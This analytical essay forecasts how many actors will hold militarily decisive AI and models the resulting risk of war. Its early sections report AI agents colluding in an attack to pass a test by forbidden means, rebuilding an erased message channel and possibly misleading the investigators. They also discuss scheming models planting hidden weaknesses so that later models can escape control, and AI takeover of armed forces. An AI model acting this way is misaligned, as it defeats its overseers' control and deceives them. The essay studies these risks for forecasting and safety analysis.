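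The agents' motives make it less clear that the group would have lasted. An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted to learn how an automated program would score their work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Most were cooperating because the same information would help each of them, and a group like that could split once its members wanted different things.

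METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and carried on, so Woodward and Rogoyski's view that the agents were following an instruction now looks too generous. But the agents were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, by means it had forbidden, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse.

The group did not hold any capability independently. Its activity fell sharply when a large share of its members, including all the main coordinators that investigators had identified, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had erased an earlier message channel on 6 July and agents had a new one within two days. According to OpenAI, agents also compromised parts of its systems after 13 July, when the period METR examined ended.

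METR's precise figures make its conclusions look more certain than they are. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

### Whether copies would act as one

In his later work on scheming, where an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power afterwards, Carlsmith explains how AI systems might cooperate without direct contact. For example, GPT-6 might be able to leave a hidden weakness in some code that would let GPT-8 escape human control. GPT-6 would gain nothing directly, but because the two models have similar designs and training data, it may expect GPT-8 to share its goals and so help advance them. Carlsmith finds this one of the more worrying possibilities. He expects GPT-6's values to be closer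 by default to GPT-8's, or to those of another company's model trained in a similar way, than to a given human's. If he is right, the values of copies of a single model would be even closer to each other.

AI systems with different goals might also make deals. Carlsmith discusses an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one AI writes a promise into its own code to share what the two win, and the other checks the code. With today's neural networks, the first AI would have to alter its own weights precisely enough to encode the promise, and the second would have to find the promise among billions of weights. They would probably also have to hide from humans that weights could be read this way. Carlsmith thinks these are strong assumptions for systems only somewhat more capable than people, especially while humans still hold most of the power.

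The July agents cooperated without anything so elaborate. METR noticed that they often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Redwood Research suggests a simpler cause for the cooperation, which is that developers train models to work in teams with other agents, where asking for help and sharing discoveries would be good habits. Redwood considers this kind of cooperation somewhat safer than cooperation between schemers. Its explanation fits the incident well, but Redwood is not fully independent, since one of its researchers worked on METR's investigation.

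Copies of an AI system may not act together, for several reasons. Each has its own instructions and memory, and Hammond and colleagues warn that agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, for example because each has information the others lack. Copies may also serve people whose interests conflict, and perfectly obedient copies would then work against each other. Carlsmith adds that different kinds of training may make AI systems' values differ more than human values do.

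Copies can also have identically worded goals that conflict. Suppose 1,000 copies each have the goal "I keep running", but there are only enough chips for 100. Each copy can then achieve its goal only at the expense of others. They might still agree to draw lots, since identical copies would be evenly matched in a fight. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems would develop goals about their own survival without some reason in their training. The July volunteers, who risked ending their own runs early, are mild evidence for his view.

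Hammond and colleagues raise a further problem with counting copies individually. A group of agents may develop goals or dangerous abilities that none of its members has, so testing one copy at a time could find no misaligned actor even if the group as a whole is misaligned.

Counting copies of the same model as one group is a sensible default if they can communicate and have similar goals. Forecasters need more evidence before grouping copies of rival companies' models, like the 500 in the example, because the agents in the July attack all came from one developer. Divisions among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Hernán Cortés fought another Spanish force in 1520, during his conquest of Mexico, and still completed the conquest.

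### Adding AI systems to a count of two states

A forecaster might expect only the United States and China to be able to defeat a major power. A misaligned AI's effect on that count would depend on whose chips and weapons it controls.

| What the misaligned AI does | Holders |
|---|---|
| Runs inside one state's forces, which can still switch it off | 2 |
| Takes control of one state's forces | 2 |
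| Builds or seizes forces of its own that neither state controls | 3 |
| Splits into two groups with separate forces and different goals | 4 |
| Takes control of both states' forces as a single group | 1 |

Double counting is most likely in the second row. If an AI system has taken over the American armed forces, a forecaster who lists both the United States and the AI counts the same missiles twice. The AI has replaced the government as the holder, so the total stays at two even though the world has become far more dangerous. During a struggle for control, each side might command part of the forces, and both would count if each part were strong enough.

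An AI system can also look like a separate actor when someone else controls it. If a developer hid instructions in an open-weight model to obey a foreign government, copies that acted against their users would be part of that government's capability, and counting them separately would overstate the number of actors.

The third row requires the most from the AI, because it would need its own supply of weapons as well as chips. But if the forecaster counts actors able to cause comparable destruction, the AI could qualify for that row with computing power alone, through a large cyber campaign. The starting count would then be higher than two, and one more holder would change it less.

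In an invented example, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance to the third row, 5 percent to an AI taking over one state, 2 percent to one AI taking over both, and the remaining 83 percent to the two governments staying in charge. The expected number of holders is then 2.08, barely above two. But there is a 17 percent chance that an AI system is among the holders, including a 5 percent chance that this happens while the total is still exactly two. A forecast that gives only the number of holders would not show whether any of them is an AI system.

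## Low and high counts: published forecasts and a worked estimate

If the count starts at two actors, a misaligned AI system adds little to it on average, but forecasters disagree about that starting point. Published forecasts range from a handful to dozens, and they concern how many actors will build frontier AI, not how many will have military power.

### The survey by the Council on Foreign Relations

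Brandt and Segal emailed their survey to members of CFR and of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes that CFR started. Between 30 April and 16 June 2026 they received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents placed a slider between 0 (two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035) and 100 (dozens could do so independently). The 46 and 54 percent in the results are the shares on either side of the midpoint. A respondent who expected eight builders had to guess where eight belongs on the scale, and could have landed on either side of the midpoint.

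Only 10 percent of respondents gave a score between 40 and 60. CFR thinks the two camps on either side hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep frontier models expensive and the number of builders small. The other expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Brandt and Segal add that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently.

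Even if the scaling camp is right that costs will be high, there could still be many builders. In Epoch AI's scenario with the fewest models near the frontier in 2030, spending on the largest cluster stops at about $30 billion. In the scenario with the most, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, because AI is so lucrative that many investors want a share.

The sample also affects the result. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 percent lived in North America. About 39 percent rated their knowledge of AI's technical development at four or five out of five, compared with 73 percent for international relations. Age mattered most. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over, who were the largest group. Excluding the oldest group turns the 54 percent majority for dozens of builders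 into a 57 percent majority for a few. Nothing in the survey suggests that older or younger respondents judge better, so the 54 percent is better evidence of who belongs to CFR than of what will happen by 2035.

The answers about what would change people's minds are more useful, because they name events that a forecaster can watch for:

- **Fewer builders:** Over 60 percent thought that a government taking over a frontier lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate the capability. For a conflict between the United States and China the figure was 53 percent, and for a binding international treaty 43 percent.
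- **More builders:** Over 65 percent thought that a major open-source frontier release, or a coalition of poorer countries pooling computing power, would spread it.
- **Little change:** Large protests against AI would have minimal effect, according to 54 percent.

A conflict between the two leading powers is also when the number of holders matters most. If these respondents are right, a peacetime count overstates how many actors would hold the capability during such a war.

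### Forecasts of the number of leading companies

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus a narrower question, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* By November 2025, the combined estimate of 67 forecasters was six. A related page, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), gives a range of 4.6 to 8.1 around that estimate. Two weeks before the deadline, the matching market on Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 6.5.

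The definition depended on training compute. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of the related question, lists the frontier labs of April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It adds that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face were among the labs that would qualify with roughly ten times more training compute. So the forecasters expected the group to grow from four to about six in under three years. Whether they were right depends on the cutoff. By mid-2025, 12 developers were known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, but only one or two had passed 10^26.

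Two companion questions resolved as yes ahead of their 2026 deadlines. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) opened in May 2023, and forecasters gave it an 85 percent chance. It resolved that September, probably because an institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon 180B model the same day. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) had a forecast of 83 percent and resolved in May 2024, within a year of opening. Two correct forecasts are too few to show that the forecasters are well calibrated. The Abu Dhabi institute has since fallen well behind the leaders, which illustrates how an actor can enter a relative count and later drop out.

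Newer forecasts also predict few entrants. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts only companies that take the lead within two years of their founding, and doesn't subtract those that later fall behind. Forecasters in 2024 gave a 49 percent chance to zero or one and 36 percent to two or three. By June 2026, after two years of rapid progress, the figures on Metaculus were almost the same, at 50 and 33 percent.

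*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, estimates when each of six well-funded start-ups with famous founders will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it is one of the five best on a recognised index or, when the company releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts place it at the frontier. The median dates run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to June 2039 for AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun. The ranges are wide. Safe Superintelligence's runs from late 2027 to 2039, and for four of the six companies the range extends to "never".

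Three of the six medians fall before 2035, but that wouldn't make the frontier three companies larger, because each model that enters the top five displaces another. The forecast is about which companies will lead, and its main relevance to estimating the number of leaders is as evidence that money and fame don't get a company into the top five quickly. FutureSearch expects the best-equipped of the six to have about 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards about ten.

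Britain's Government Office for Science also expects a few large technology companies to keep dominating frontier AI, according to Financial Express' *AI and 2030*. This expectation comes from a set of scenarios published in June 2026, which its writers did not intend as predictions.

The company forecasts therefore point to five to eight leading developers, nearly all in the United States and China. Eight developers could still mean two holders if each company is counted with its government.

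### What happened to the nuclear forecasts

Forecasters have tried to count the future holders of a decisive weapon before. In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003), but the actual number was five. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, he said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, quotes him as adding that 15, 20 or 25 were possible in the 1970s.

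Four countries had nuclear weapons when he spoke, so he was warning of between 11 and 21 newcomers. By the end of the 1970s there were about three newcomers: China, Israel, and India, which had tested one device but hadn't built an arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

But Kennedy's warning was conditional. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (RealClearWorld, 2021) quotes him more fully, including the words "unless we are successful", meaning in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Gard's version replaces them with an ellipsis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August, and the non-proliferation treaty followed in 1968. If a warning helps to prevent what it describes, it later looks like a bad forecast, and nobody can say how much of the gap between 20 and seven came from those efforts.

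*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), the main study of past nuclear proliferation forecasts, covers six decades of American intelligence estimates and expert writing in English. The forecasts were far too high overall, and independent experts did worse than the intelligence agencies. In the early decades, forecasters focused on which countries had the technology and paid too little attention to which ones wanted a bomb, and many countries had good reasons not to build one. The superpowers also held numbers down by promising to defend some states and threatening others, although they sometimes spread the technology themselves.

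According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed said that Sweden and Switzerland stopped their nuclear weapons programs early because of the cost, and that Argentina and Brazil gave up the idea once the Cold War ended. Reed thought there could well be more than nine nuclear states without diplomacy, deals, economics and the occasional conflict.

Nuclear forecasters correctly predicted that no other state would match the two superpowers' arsenals, and their lists of potential nuclear states included every country that eventually built the bomb. Their timing was poor. A CIA report issued in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. They underestimated a determined rival and overestimated everyone else, and AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake by underestimating China and overestimating countries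 much further down the list.

*Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) criticises both optimists and pessimists about nuclear weapons for assuming that the number of holders has only ever gone up. South Africa built several bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The number of actors with decisive AI capability could fall more easily, because a bomb from 1960 can still destroy a city, while a model from 2026 may be useless against an opponent with models from 2030.

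The nuclear record is a reason to lower high forecasts for AI, but probably not by the full amount. A government has to decide to build a bomb and then spend years on a project with no other use. It will get capable AI without such a decision, because its companies want it. Inspectors can also monitor enrichment plants, whereas model weights can be copied in hours. Intent matters later, when a government decides whether to build AI into its forces and whether to pay for independence from its supplier. A country that trusts an American guarantee may do neither. The cut-off of June 2026 gave such countries a reason for doubt, though it lasted less than three weeks.

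### A worked estimate

No published forecast counts independent holders of militarily decisive AI, so the estimate below builds a count from the conditions that an actor has to meet:

holders = pool × access × fielding × independence, added up over all the pools

The pool is the number of candidates of one kind, and each of the other terms is the share of the remaining candidates that meet that condition. Every input is an assumption. The estimate also assumes that some model will be capable enough; if none is, the answer is zero. The low and high cases are meant to span what a reasonable person might believe about the mid-2030s.

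| Pool | Case | Access | Fielding | Independence | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 superpowers | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 firms | Low | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 8 firms | High | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 other states | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 15 other states | High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.56 |
| 200 armed groups | Low | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 armed groups | High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 18 |

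The low case adds up to about 2.3 holders and the high case to about 29. AI systems acting for themselves would add to either total.

Both the low and high cases treat the United States and China as certain holders. This assumption is generous to China, given its shortage of chips, and would be wrong for both countries if the test were the ability to disarm a major nuclear power.

**Firms.** Eight is the top of the Metaculus range for leading developers. They own their models, so access is 1. They have no troops or arms factories, so fielding is only 0.1 in the low case. The high case uses 0.3 on the assumption that some of them could do enough damage by hacking alone. The independence figure of 0.5 is hard to defend, because it means that half of the firms able to fight could do so against their government's wishes, and Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours.

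The pool of 15 other states could be Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. An index by the consultancy BCG, reported in Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China*, puts seven economies in its top tier for AI readiness: the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The index measures skills, investment and regulation but not armed forces, so it is a weak check on the pool, though it suggests that 15 is generous. Using five states instead of 15 would lower the high case by about five holders.

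The access figure of 0.2 assumes something like the "Chokepoint World" described in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026, written with two colleagues at Carnegie), where AI progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the cheap alternatives. Developers there have learned to stop distillation, and Washington is able and motivated to keep the strongest systems from foreigners. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the cut-off of June 2026. But Washington soon lifted the restrictions, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. If that continues, an access figure of 0.9 is reasonable for any task with a fixed threshold, though too high for a contest with a major power at the frontier.

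For fielding, 0.7 fits if stopping an invasion counts as defeating a major power, but even 0.2 is too high if the test is destroying its forces far from home. For independence, 0.8 suits a short war fought with downloaded models, and 0.3 suits a war long enough for the models to become outdated and the chips to wear out.

**Armed groups.** The starting figure of 200 groups is a round number with little evidence to support it. Independence is 1 because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Access is 0.9 if publishers keep releasing strong open models and 0.2 if they stop before models are dangerous enough. With access at 0.9, a fielding value of 0.1 means that 18 groups could cause destruction on the scale of a lost war. No group has come close to doing that with AI, and the obstacle to a biological weapon is mostly laboratory work. An upper fielding value of 0.01 seems more sensible for now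 and would give about two groups.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input and holds the rest fixed, using the input's high value for the low case and its low value for the high case.

| Input changed | Low case (2.3) becomes | High case (28.8) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Other states' access | 2.9 | 22.9 |
| Other states' fielding | 2.7 | 23.4 |
| Other states' independence | 2.6 | 24.0 |
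| Firms' fielding | 2.4 | 28.0 |
| Firms' independence | 2.6 | 27.8 |
| Armed groups' access | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Armed groups' fielding | 6.3 | 10.8 |

Armed groups account for most of the difference between the low and high cases. Without them, the high case falls from 29 to about 11. They also belong in a separate count of actors able to cause mass destruction, whereas most of the other states are in the pool because of their armies. Forecasters get to "dozens" by adding the two counts. For wars between states, the relevant range is 2.3 to 10.8. For catastrophic attacks, it makes more sense to look at armed groups separately and debate the 0.1 figure.

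In the low case, changing any single input for the other states has little effect on the total. Raising their access from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the number of states with a capable model from 3 to 13.5, but raises the total only from 2.3 to 2.9, because most of the added states still can't field the model or would lose it in a dispute. Raising all three inputs together increases the total to 9.6. Someone who thinks open-weight releases will give everyone a strong model, but who otherwise agrees with the low case, should therefore still expect about three holders.

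Dropping the fielding and independence conditions shows how much of the disagreement comes from confusing access with holding. Counting every superpower, firm and state that has access, but no armed groups, gives 13 actors in the low case and 23.5 in the high case. A forecaster who used the low case and counted only access would publish a higher number than one who used the high case and applied all the conditions, which gives 10.8, even though the first forecaster expects fewer actors to have access.

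The formula has no term for intent, which the early nuclear forecasters overlooked. Kennedy's figures for newcomers were four to seven times too high. If the same error applied to the 15 other states in the high case, they would add between one and two holders instead of 7.6, and the total without armed groups would be between four and a little over five. That discount is probably too large, because governments will acquire AI without having to decide to build a weapon. The inputs may also include some of it already, because a state that trusts its ally won't spend much on independence. With every input at the midpoint of its range and no discount for intent, the estimate is 4.5 holders without armed groups.

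Averages like these can mislead because one event often changes an input for every state at once. In the high case, an average of 9.45 other states have a model and can field it, and 80 percent of those are independent. The 80 percent could mean that about two of the nine or ten depend too heavily on a supplier, or that there is a 20 percent chance of Washington cutting off all of them in the middle of a war. The average is 7.6 either way. In the second version, there would be nine or ten independent holders if supply continued and none if Washington cut it off, so a government that had planned for seven or eight would be wrong in both cases.

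## From the number of actors to the risk of war

Even if a government knew exactly how many actors would hold militarily decisive AI, it would still have to estimate how much danger each one added. That depends on how a catastrophe, meaning a war between major powers or destruction on that scale, would start. One actor might cause it alone, for example by releasing a pathogen, or two might fight each other. A single event, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a hidden flaw in a model that many armed forces use, might also endanger all of them at once.

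### Three formulas for the same count

Suppose each of *N* holders has a chance *p* of starting a catastrophe in a given year, whatever the others do. One holder refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The yearly risk is the chance that at least one doesn't:

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If catastrophes come from wars between two holders, the exponent is the number of pairs. With a yearly chance *q* for each pair:

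risk = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

If a shared cause with yearly chance *c* accounts for most of the risk, and each holder adds only a small *p*:

risk = 1 − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table applies these formulas to the low estimate of about two holders and the high estimates of 11 excluding armed groups and 29 including them. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Holders | Pairs | Each holder alone (0.5% each) | Each pair (0.1% each) | Shared cause (3%, plus 0.01% per holder) |
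|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 11 | 55 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 29 | 406 | 13.5% | 33.4% | 3.3% |

As the number of holders grows from 2 to 29, the risk rises about 14-fold if it comes from holders acting alone and more than 300-fold if it comes from pairs of holders. The two columns match at 11 holders only because 11 holders times 0.5 equals 55 pairs times 0.1.

The choice of formula affects what a government should pay for. Cutting the number of holders from 29 to 11 would remove 28 percentage points of yearly risk in the pair column, 8 in the single-holder column and 0.2 in the shared-cause column. If the shared cause is the main danger, the government would do more good by spending the money on reducing that cause.

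Small yearly rates also add up. With 11 holders at 0.5 percent each, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 42 percent.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas treat all holders as identical, but some may be far more likely than others to start a catastrophe. Suppose one of the 11 holders has a 5 percent yearly chance of starting one and the other ten have 0.05 percent each. The average is still 0.5 percent, and the total risk is 5.5 percent, almost the same as before. Disarming the dangerous holder would cut the risk to 0.5 percent, while disarming one of the others would leave it at 5.4. A policy that reduces the count by persuading the most cooperative states to give up the capability would therefore reduce the risk very little.

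The single-holder formula also assumes that the holders' dangers are independent, but the same recession or faulty warning software could affect several holders at once. If the 11 holders' dangers always struck in the same year, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.5 percent. If they never struck in the same year, it would be 5.5 percent. Independence gives 5.4 percent, which is close to the maximum. Linked dangers are worse in another way, because several catastrophes would happen together. The range of 0.5 to 5.5 percent holds only if each holder's own chance stays at 0.5 percent, and one war could easily raise everyone else's.

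The pair formula assumes that every holder threatens every other. This is clearly wrong for the count of 29, where 153 of the 406 pairs consist of two armed groups, which would mostly aim their weapons at governments. It is doubtful for states too, since the nine nuclear powers make 36 pairs but hardly anyone worries about a war between Britain and France. If each of the nine weaker holders in the count of 11 could get into a catastrophic war only with the two superpowers, there would be 19 dangerous pairs and a yearly risk of 1.9 percent. Adding the 18 armed groups, with one enemy each, would make 37 pairs and a risk of 3.6 percent. The risk would still grow with the number of holders, but far more slowly than in the table, which gives 33.4 percent for 29 holders.

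Finally, *p* may depend on *N*. If holders become more careful as their number grows, the risk rises more slowly than the formulas predict, and could even fall. In the single-holder formula, for 11 holders to be no more dangerous than two, each would have to be about five and a half times less likely to start a catastrophe. In the pair formula, each pair would have to be 55 times less likely to go to war. Most of the disagreement about whether the spread of powerful weapons is dangerous is about whether *p* could realistically fall that much.

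### The case that more holders mean more danger

The most pessimistic model comes from a physician in the California National Guard, who was trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the single-holder formula over many years. *E* is the number of individuals, groups or states able to end civilisation, and *P* is each one's yearly chance of doing so, whether through hatred, folly, mental illness or accident. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), and the median survival time is roughly:

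median years = 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*)

At the invented rate of 0.5 percent, the median is 69 years with two holders, 13 years with 11, and just under five years with 29.

Sotos puts *E* at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, but expects biotechnology to raise it enormously. As a rough guide to how many people might one day have the skills, he counted more than 1.5 million scientists who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five papers. If 10,000 people could end civilisation and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a year, there would be a 1 percent chance of it happening within ten years.

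He also shows that the time available shortens as the number of holders grows. If there were initially two holders at 0.5 percent each and their number grew by 10 percent a year, the median time would fall from 69 years to about 21, when there would be 16 holders.

Sotos claims that these survival times are a best case, because any variation in *P* around its average would shorten them. He is right if *P* differs from one holder to another. If one holder is certain to act, for example, disaster is certain however harmless the others are. But he is wrong if all holders share the same *P* and nobody knows what it is. Suppose *P* for each of the 11 holders is either 0.1 or 0.9 percent, the same for all of them, with equal probability. The average is 0.5 percent, but the ten-year risk is 37 percent, compared with 42 percent if *P* were known to be 0.5 percent. A forecaster who is unsure of a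 shared *P* and uses only its average will therefore overstate the danger over long periods.

The model fits biological weapons better than wars between states. Sotos assumes that holders act independently and that nobody changes behaviour after a near miss, whereas governments watch one another constantly. He allows that defences could reduce *E* but doubts they would come in time, because someone would have to detect a new pathogen, develop a remedy and make perhaps billions of doses before the disease spread.

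### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers the hypothesis that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In what he calls today's "semi-anarchic default condition", states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

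Two of Bostrom's examples closely match the formulas. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but he thinks that out of billions of people a few hundred would each destroy a city. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The danger comes from the number of holders, as in the single-holder formula.

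In "safe first strike", only a few states have the weapons, but whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed. Each side then has reason to attack out of fear that the other will. This could happen with only two holders, and it would raise *q* for that pair far above 0.1 percent. At a *q* of 10 percent, two holders would be more dangerous than 11 are in the table. A state that could disarm its rival with AI might create the same situation, so having only two holders is reassuring only if neither can disarm the other.

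Bostrom's argument also suggests that reducing the number of dangerous people might help less than the single-holder formula implies. Nobody knows whether it would take one, a thousand or a million of them to devastate civilisation with a new technology. If each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the true number, halving the number of dangerous people crosses only a small part of the total range, and he guesses that it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent. Under the single-holder formula, halving the number of holders roughly halves the risk when the risk is small. The results differ because the formula assumes that one catastrophe is enough, while Bostrom allows for weapons that would have to go off hundreds of times.

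Bostrom's remedies are far more intrusive policing and much stronger global government. In one illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He makes no overall recommendation and acknowledges that such a system could help a dictatorship survive.

### When well-meaning actors add to the danger

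More holders can also mean more danger even when all of them want what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) considers a step that any one of several actors can take and that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, one overly optimistic actor is enough to cause the harm, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

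In their main example, the true value of the step is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly judges the step to be good about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors, 85 percent with 11, and over 99 percent with 29.

A single group acting on its own judgment can undo the restraint of all the others, as happened with the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, people believed that only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The closest parallel in AI is the release of open-weight models, since a single developer who judges a model safe can release it. Another would be a government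 that sabotaged a rival's AI project because it sincerely believed it was saving the world.

The curse also applies when one actor can block something that needs everyone's consent. If each holder independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing to join a treaty, the chance of all joining would be 81 percent with two holders, 31 percent with 11 and 5 percent with 29. More holders could therefore make war more likely by making agreements to prevent it harder to reach, even if none became more aggressive.

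But actors who understand the curse can counteract it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how good the step should look before an actor takes it, if all the actors reason in the same way and know how many others there are. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four above 1. If the true value is −1 and everyone follows these rules, the chance that somebody takes the step is 16 percent with one actor, 12 percent with two and 9 percent with four. Each actor becomes so much more cautious that the total risk falls as the number grows. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a mistake to say that the curse affects all agents as such.

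This only helps if the actors share a goal. If a government would start a war for its own benefit, the fact that ten others could also start one gives it no reason to hold back. It might still hold back for fear of retaliation, and the best-known argument that more holders can bring peace rests on that fear.

### Waltz against Sagan

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made that argument about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He thinks the weapons change the behaviour of the states that have them. The common view that the chance of nuclear war rises with the number of nuclear states, which the single-holder formula expresses, leaves this out. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France went carelessly into the Crimean War because they expected an easy victory. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely careful because they had little to gain and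 might lose everything. A state that can deter attack also has less reason to seize territory to protect itself. Waltz therefore expects *p* to fall when a state gets the bomb, as long as the weapons spread slowly, since rapid changes can be unsettling.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title, Waltz argues that "more may be better" and Scott Sagan that "more will be worse". Sagan worries more about organisations than leaders. He thinks more nuclear states mean more chances of an accident, a miscalculation or a military following its own routines at the wrong moment. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, Waltz thinks that nuclear weapons make weak states especially cautious and would have made Iraq more careful. If Sagan is right, the caution of a weak state's leaders may not help much, because they may not fully control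 the people who guard the weapons.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the Sagan–Waltz debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That point is strong if the aim is to avoid any nuclear use, but weaker if the aim is to minimise deaths. If nuclear weapons prevented even one conventional war as large as the Second World War, that would count heavily in Waltz's favour.

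Some of Waltz's reasoning applies poorly to AI. He says that if nuclear weapons made attacking more effective, they would make war more likely, and more so the more widely they spread. Nuclear missiles favour deterrence because they do not have to fight other missiles, so one side's old missiles still work after the other side improves its own. Waltz contrasts them with the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made older ships obsolete in 1906. AI used for battle planning is more like the *Dreadnought*, since a newer model may beat an older one. Rivals would then find it harder to judge who was stronger, and Waltz thinks misjudgements of this kind cause wars.

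He also thinks two great powers are safer than several, because each knows who threatens it and who has to respond. Among several, alliances shift, it is less clear who has to respond, and everyone is less sure of the balance of power. He did not fear that nuclear weapons would end the two-power world, because being a great power takes a huge economy as well as a bomb. A state able to defeat a major power with AI would be much closer to being a great power. By Waltz's theory, 11 holders of that capability would probably be more dangerous than two. His optimism about the spread of weapons applies better to AI that helps a state defend itself.

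### The danger of a single holder

With only one holder there are no pairs, so the pair formula gives a risk of zero. The single-holder formula gives 0.5 percent, lower than for any larger number. But both formulas leave out the danger that the one holder will dominate everybody else. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, warns that the holder could permanently impose values that most people reject, that ruthless people could fight their way to the top of the organisation controlling the AI, and that one accident or successful attack could affect the whole system. Bostrom similarly worries that if a harmful ideology took control of a world government, people might never be allowed to try an alternative. The Foresight post also accepts that having many holders has its own dangers, such as wider access to biological weapons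 and constant attempts to seize power.

Trying to reach a single holder is dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers of a race (war, loss of control and a takeover at home) as barriers that a state would have to clear in turn. If it had a 20 percent chance of failing at each, about half of attempts would fail. By contrast, the thought experiment in which many AI systems are safer than one assumes that the contest is already over.

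Including domination in the estimate changes how the total risk varies with the number of holders. Suppose the yearly chance of domination is 5 percent with one holder, 1 percent with two and close to zero with 11, and that each holder also has the 0.5 percent chance of starting a catastrophe. The total is then 5.5 percent with one holder, 2.0 percent with two and 5.4 percent with 11. With these invented figures, the risk falls and then rises as the number of holders grows, and it is about the same with one holder as with 11.

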